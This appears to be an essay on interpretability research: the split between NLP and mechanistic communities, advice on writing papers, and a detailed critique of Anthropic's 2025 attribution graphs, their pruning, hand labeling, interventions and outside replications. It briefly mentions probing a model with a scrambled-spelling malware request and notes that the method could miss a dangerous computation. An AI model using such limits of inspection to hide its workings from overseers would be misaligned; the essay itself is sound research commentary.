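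According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the communities had little contact because they published in different places. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the mechanistic community was growing, and its members may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

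NLP researchers complained that newcomers were reinventing their methods without citing them. Saphra and Wiegreffe's examples include activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Nanda's guide to the field traced activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Popular tutorials often began their history in 2021 or 2022, so a beginner could easily repeat such mistakes.

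Saphra and Wiegreffe also distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic". In its narrow technical sense, the word describes research that finds causal steps between a network's input and output. More loosely, it can mean any study of a network's internals, anything written by members of the mechanistic community, or all interpretability research. They think many NLP researchers have adopted the label because the students and money are in mechanistic interpretability. Readers can infer little about a paper's evidence from the label, since it may describe the paper's method or only the community its authors belong to.

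Saphra and Wiegreffe's point that NLP researchers had worked on sparse coding for years applies directly to the 2023 reports. Potts singles out SPINE, a sparse autoencoder for word representations from 2017, as deserving far more credit. Anthropic's informal article cites SPINE and several related papers. The 2023 preprint of the conference paper does not, although it does credit one of the 2020 papers on activation patching. Evidently, a conference paper can omit relevant history that a self-published article includes.

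Nobody seems to have published a formal reply to *Mechanistic?*. Olah and Nanda both discussed the paper with Saphra and Wiegreffe before it was published. On a 2023 panel, Nanda had conceded that mechanistic researchers were engaging more with general machine learning conferences but not with specialist NLP venues. One reason was those venues' restrictive policy on preprints, which they have since dropped. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with much of the field's popularity and want the two groups to work together.

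### The case for a short paper

Nanda, who helped write Anthropic's 2021 article and found it too dense, now strongly advocates conventional papers. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) recommends building a paper around one to three specific claims, supporting them with rigorous evidence, and fitting them into a narrative that readers will remember. Readers rarely take away more than a few sentences, and which ones they take away is left to chance unless the author chooses them.

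Nanda suggests spending about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined, because readers spend about the same total time on each. This applies the research debt essay's reasoning to the parts of a paper. The Bau Lab's *Week 11*, a university course page on writing interpretability papers, similarly warns that most people will see only the title, abstract or figures, and says that the figures and captions should tell the main story by themselves.

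Cunningham's paper fits this model well. Its abstract makes two main claims, that the features are more interpretable than those from other methods and that they let researchers locate the causes of a behavior more precisely, and the paper supports each with an experiment. Bricken and colleagues also name their most important claim, that their features have clearer meanings than neurons, but they also discuss splitting, similarities between models, and chains of features that generate HTML. An editor who followed Nanda's advice strictly might have cut feature splitting, which became one of the ideas other researchers used most.

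Nanda advises authors to compare a new method with the strongest alternatives, say how they chose their examples, and include some chosen at random. Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability researchers often neglect good baselines because they rely so much on qualitative evidence, and that the best papers have both.

A clear, specific narrative can still mislead, as Nanda found while studying a small network. Nanda worked out which algorithm the network should use before seeing the main evidence, which then seemed to confirm it. Later researchers found that the network was doing something different. Nanda recommends spending a good part of a project trying to disprove one's own narrative.

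### What reviewers catch and miss

The conference paper had to pass peer review. Casper points out that Anthropic does not submit its interpretability articles to peer review, and thinks reviewers might have objected to sweeping claims and missing references in the 2024 follow-up. One missing reference was to research on "interpretability illusions", in which the examples that most strongly activate a unit suggest a simple meaning that the unit doesn't have. The prospect of review can also improve a paper before anyone reads it. Cunningham's preprint already contained the comparisons with other methods that a reviewer would have asked for.

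Anthropic's article received only invited comments, but Nanda repeated its central experiment, which conference reviewers seldom have time to do. More than half the features in the new autoencoder were almost never active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction, which Nanda could not interpret. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar group of features in their own dictionaries and left them out of their ratings.

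Conference reviewers also have their own biases. According to the Bau Lab's course page, they accept about a quarter of submissions and look for reasons to reject the rest. The page calls one kind of borderline paper a "cockroach", which is unexciting but impossible to kill, and another a "puppy with six toes", which is delightful but has an obvious flaw. Reviewers often accept the first kind and reject many of the second. An article with one human rater, a toy model and 90 dictionaries of features has at least one obvious flaw.

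## Attribution graphs in 2025: from computed graph to drawn diagram

A dashboard describes one feature, but explaining a model's answer also requires knowing how features influence one another. On March 27, 2025, Anthropic's team published two long articles about a way to find this out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to compute an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output for one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

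The researchers' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might be identifying Texas as the state and then finding its capital, or it might have memorized a similar sentence, and it could produce the same answer either way. In the published diagram, a box labeled "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both routes lead to "say Austin". The researchers had to discard a great deal to make the diagram this easy to follow.

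### A stand-in for the MLP layers

Units in the MLP layers often have several meanings, so the team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to replace these layers. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it learns to predict the MLP layers' outputs, and each of its features can contribute to the predictions for its own layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

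The transcoder is not a very accurate copy of the MLP layers, with a normalized error of 21.7 percent for Haiku. In a smaller research model, where the error was about half that, the team replaced the MLP layers completely with the transcoder. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features missed. The patched model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but nobody can interpret an error node or trace where it came from. When the researchers tested Haiku with a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't find out why the model refused.

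Training determines what the features are, but people choose how many there are and how sparse they should be. Ameisen and colleagues chose the sparsity partly by checking what gave interpretable results in their graph viewer, so readability was already influencing the result.

The team also fixes the attention amounts at their values for the prompt. As in the 2021 framework, this separates what a head copies from why it attends where it does, and the graph covers only the copying. The team chose case studies in which this omission matters little, but it matters a lot for the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" and omits the mechanism that found it, an induction head that attends to what followed "Aunt" last time. The 2021 article had explained that mechanism in a much smaller model,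 and Ameisen and colleagues admit that leaving it out could be seen as a regression.

### Computing and pruning

With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the earlier feature's activation and wₛₜ is the total weight of the direct routes from it to the later feature. In an invented example, a Texas feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature contributes 2 to that feature's input. These contributions add up to the later feature's total input, so this step requires no judgment.

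The standard attribution graph leaves out features with zero activation because they contribute nothing. This is a problem when the explanation is that a feature was switched off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for famous people suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but has to suspect them first and add them to the graph by hand.

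Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Software ranks the nodes by how much they influence the output along all possible paths. It takes the absolute values of each node's incoming connections, rescales them to add up to 1, and collects them in a table, A. Then it computes

B = A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix A contains the direct connections, A² contains the two-step paths, and so on. If the Texas features supply 0.6 of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 0.5 of the input to the output "Austin", that path contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct connection of 0.1 from Texas to the output would bring the total to 0.4.

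By default, the software keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98 percent of the influence in the remaining graph. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and set them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph readable. The table shows how the node threshold affects the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of an invented security group.

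| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the nodes' input comes from parts the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors. Researchers who wanted a smaller diagram could halve the default graph, which lowered the score by another 0.12.

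### Labeling and grouping by hand

After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. From this point on, people make most of the decisions. They open a page for each feature, look at the texts that activate it and give it a label. Emmanuel Ameisen, the lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, demonstrated this in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a June 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. For one feature, the word after the highlighted text was "habit" in every example, so the team had labeled the feature "say habit". The team sometimes started from labels written by software, but generally found human ones more reliable.

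The researchers then combine features with similar roles into a single box, which they call a supernode. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, but they left this out of the label because it is irrelevant to the prompt. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, they grouped features for Jordan and other celebrities with one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

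Grouping features makes sense because the transcoder tends to split concepts too finely. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labeled "say Austin" may likewise describe something that several features do only together.

But Ameisen and colleagues group features by whichever shared property matters for the claim they are making, and found no automated method that could produce all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent the groups were and left readers to judge. Someone who already expects two-step reasoning will easily see a "Texas" box. The main safeguard is that the team fixed its labels and groups before testing them on the model.

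Labels can also be wrong. Addition is one of the few subjects where the team could check them thoroughly, by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers had labeled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, based on examples in ordinary text. Every example fitted that label, but the feature actually responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Similar mistakes in the Dallas graph would be much harder to find, because nobody can list every text about Texas.

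### Drawing the boxes

Software can calculate how strongly the boxes are connected, but people choose which boxes to draw and where to put them. They leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that only indicates that a prompt is about mathematics. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the model's behavior their drawn diagrams account for. The completeness scores above apply to the pruned graphs, not to the diagrams that most readers will remember.

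Each case study links to the interactive graph the team used, so readers can at least look at what was left out. Lindsey and colleagues recommend trying it, but they warn that it takes time to learn and say that readers can follow the article without it, so most readers probably won't use it.

### Testing the diagram on the real model

The graph describes a version of Haiku with stand-in parts, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They suppressed each group of features by pushing its activations below zero. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with something that wasn't a capital.

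To change only the middle step, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had been only a byproduct of a memorized sentence, this swap should not have produced California's capital.

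These tests provide the best evidence in the example, though some parts are easier to pass than they look. When one box feeds directly into another, suppressing the first will nearly always weaken the second, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. The harder test is whether the rest of the chain, including the final answer, changes as predicted. The researchers also had some freedom in how they intervened. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the answer, and when adding new features they often used activations well above the normal range. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

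The swap therefore shows that the Texas features can determine the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on them. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, and concluded that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Ameisen's short version of the example in the interview mentions only the intermediate step, presumably because two-step reasoning makes a better story than a mix of both routes in unknown proportions.

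In a broader check on 20 prompts in the smaller research model, Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in each graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was fairly good, at 0.72. In a separate test, they disturbed the patched model and the original in the same way. The two responded similarly one layer later, but their responses differed much more after many layers.

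### Two articles, many arrows and a show of hands

Ameisen told Latent Space that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is for people who want to know how models behave, while *Circuit Tracing* is for those who doubt that a so-called feature is really a feature, or who want to know what can go wrong. Anthropic also made a blog post and a short video for the general public. Ameisen thought this range of material worked well because the subject is complicated.

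The split makes the findings much easier to read but separates them from some of the doubts. Anyone who reads only the case studies will miss the remark, in an appendix to the other article, that the pruning thresholds were arbitrary. But Lindsey and colleagues put their most important warnings in the introduction to the case studies.

The team collected and checked the experimental results, then drew each diagram individually, starting on a whiteboard and ending in JavaScript. Colleagues with long experience in data visualization built tools so that other researchers could make diagrams too, but Ameisen still spent "a good amount of time aligning arrows". The interactive graph viewer took much more work than the diagrams, but the team needed it for its own research. Lindsey and colleagues say that the raw graphs are not very useful without the viewer, which they count among their most important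 contributions.

One of the podcast's hosts suggested that such a production might take a month. Ameisen replied that this one was unusually large, with a huge methods paper and ten case studies. Ameisen guessed that a later update on one of the cases, which Ameisen hadn't worked on, had taken a few days, including its diagram. Anthropic's researchers did this work as part of their jobs, whereas Distill had relied on volunteers for similar work.

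To illustrate the benefit, Ameisen described a team meeting from a couple of months earlier. Someone asked how many people were there at least partly because they had read one of these papers and found it compelling. Ameisen shyly raised a hand and was surprised to see that everyone else had too.

This testimony comes from people who joined. Readers who found the papers unconvincing or gave up halfway were not in the room, and people may be quicker to raise a hand when their colleagues do. The enthusiasm of those who joined also doesn't show whether they had understood the papers correctly. Still, a company that competes for researchers might reasonably pay for a lot of work aligning arrows in diagrams if it helps recruit even a few.

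### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this figure is hard to estimate precisely, and it depends on what they count as satisfying. Even in the successful cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. In their best-known example, the model chooses "rabbit" as a rhyme before it starts writing the line, but they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack the right features.

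The published cases are therefore a selection of successes, as the article says. A researcher who tries new prompts can expect disappointing results on about three in four. When the method works, someone with practice can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, although testing it takes longer.

That success rate is good enough for exploring a model but poor for certifying that it is safe. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that the method would miss a dangerous computation, so failing to find one would be only slightly reassuring.

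### Other people's graphs

In May 2025, Anthropic announced a free software library that let outsiders make attribution graphs of public models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows, with Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Neuronpedia, the site that hosts feature dashboards, added a page where visitors can type in a prompt and get a graph without installing anything. This matters because training a transcoder takes a lot of computation, which Ameisen and colleagues estimated at about 3,800 hours on a single high-end processor for a model with 9 billion parameters.

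Neuronpedia's users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by mid-June and a little over 7,000 by early August. Most of the graphs came in the first two weeks or so, which looks like a burst of curiosity followed by a smaller group of regular users. The figures don't show how many people were involved or whether they tested anything they saw.

The August figure comes from *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint report in which Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations compared their experiences. They had given Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a similar prompt about Dallas. The model also activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, again with shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Neuronpedia has a public graph of the Dallas prompt on the same model, where readers can look for the shortcuts. This replicates the finding on another company's model,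 but not fully independently, since Anthropic researchers co-wrote the report and had mentored the library's developers.

The most informative outside check is Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wrote its own software to compute the graphs and chose a task whose mechanism researchers already knew. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the small language model GPT-2 should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found units in GPT-2 that do this by lowering the scores of earlier years and raising those of later ones.

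Goodfire found features that favor larger numbers, but they were less tidy than the known units. The top-ranked feature for one possible answer promotes numbers above 60 almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it would support 62 even after 90. Another contributes only when the year is exactly 11. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The strangest one promotes even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a pair such as "pros and cons".

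Goodfire concluded that the method finds relevant features without much custom work but gives a less clean picture than the earlier study. It selected the features using a single prompt, and thinks that combining several might have removed some distractions. It also skipped grouping features by hand. If it had put the large-number features into a box labeled "greater than" and left out the rest as uninteresting, the diagram would have looked as neat as the Dallas one, but readers would not have learned about the features that don't fit.

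The joint report describes a similar problem with addition. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not shape. They also compare a graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how the model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

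Researchers have since worked on some of these gaps. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced an extension of Neuronpedia's circuit tracing to attention. Other researchers question whether the stand-in is needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary MLP units describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and traces circuits through the units directly. The original units leave no reconstruction error, so this would remove one of the method's largest losses. Ameisen and colleagues had found units clearly worse than transcoder features, but their comparisons set weak activations to zero, which discards part of what the units do.

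### Several diagrams for one answer

*Circuit Tracing* shows how much a diagram can depend on the method. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model should answer "Denmark". With a transcoder trained separately for each layer, the graph contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces this chain to features in the first layer, which makes the graph far easier to read. But only the longer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the model works this way, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

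In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on logical functions, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behavior, that a single circuit could have several interpretations, and that different algorithms could match the same network. All of these explanations passed the usual tests. Large language models might be less ambiguous, but nobody can check this by listing all their candidate explanations.

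Test results can also depend on how researchers run the tests. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who found that a circuit's faithfulness score can change a lot with seemingly minor differences in how researchers remove the rest of the network. Ameisen and colleagues add that parts of the model that were inactive on the original prompt could respond to an intervention and dampen its effect. The graph would not show this, because it includes only active features.

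Anthropic's researchers answer much of this by saying that the graphs are hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues say they can't be certain of conclusions about Haiku drawn from a graph, and that they rely on experiments with the model itself. They also argue that finding a hypothesis is often harder than testing one, and that a graph can suggest mechanisms nobody would have guessed. The rhyming example supports this last point, since they had expected the model to improvise its rhymes.

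This is a good defense of using graphs for research, but a weaker one of the finished diagram, because an experiment can confirm one of the diagram's predictions without confirming the rest of it. Suppose one diagram shows nearly all of the support for "Austin" coming through "Texas", and another shows most of it coming through the shortcut. Both predict that a strong enough intervention replacing "Texas" with "California" will make the model say "Sacramento". That result would support the "Texas" box in both diagrams, but it wouldn't help a reader choose between them.

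### From diagrams to text

Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone and thought they would probably move on to significantly different ones. By 2026 some newer tools produced text instead of graphs, so readers didn't have to label features or follow arrows. In May, Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* that it was collaborating with Anthropic on natural language autoencoders, which Neuronpedia describes as translating a model's internal thoughts into text.

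A fluent passage can still be wrong, just as a neat diagram can, so researchers have to test it on the model too.
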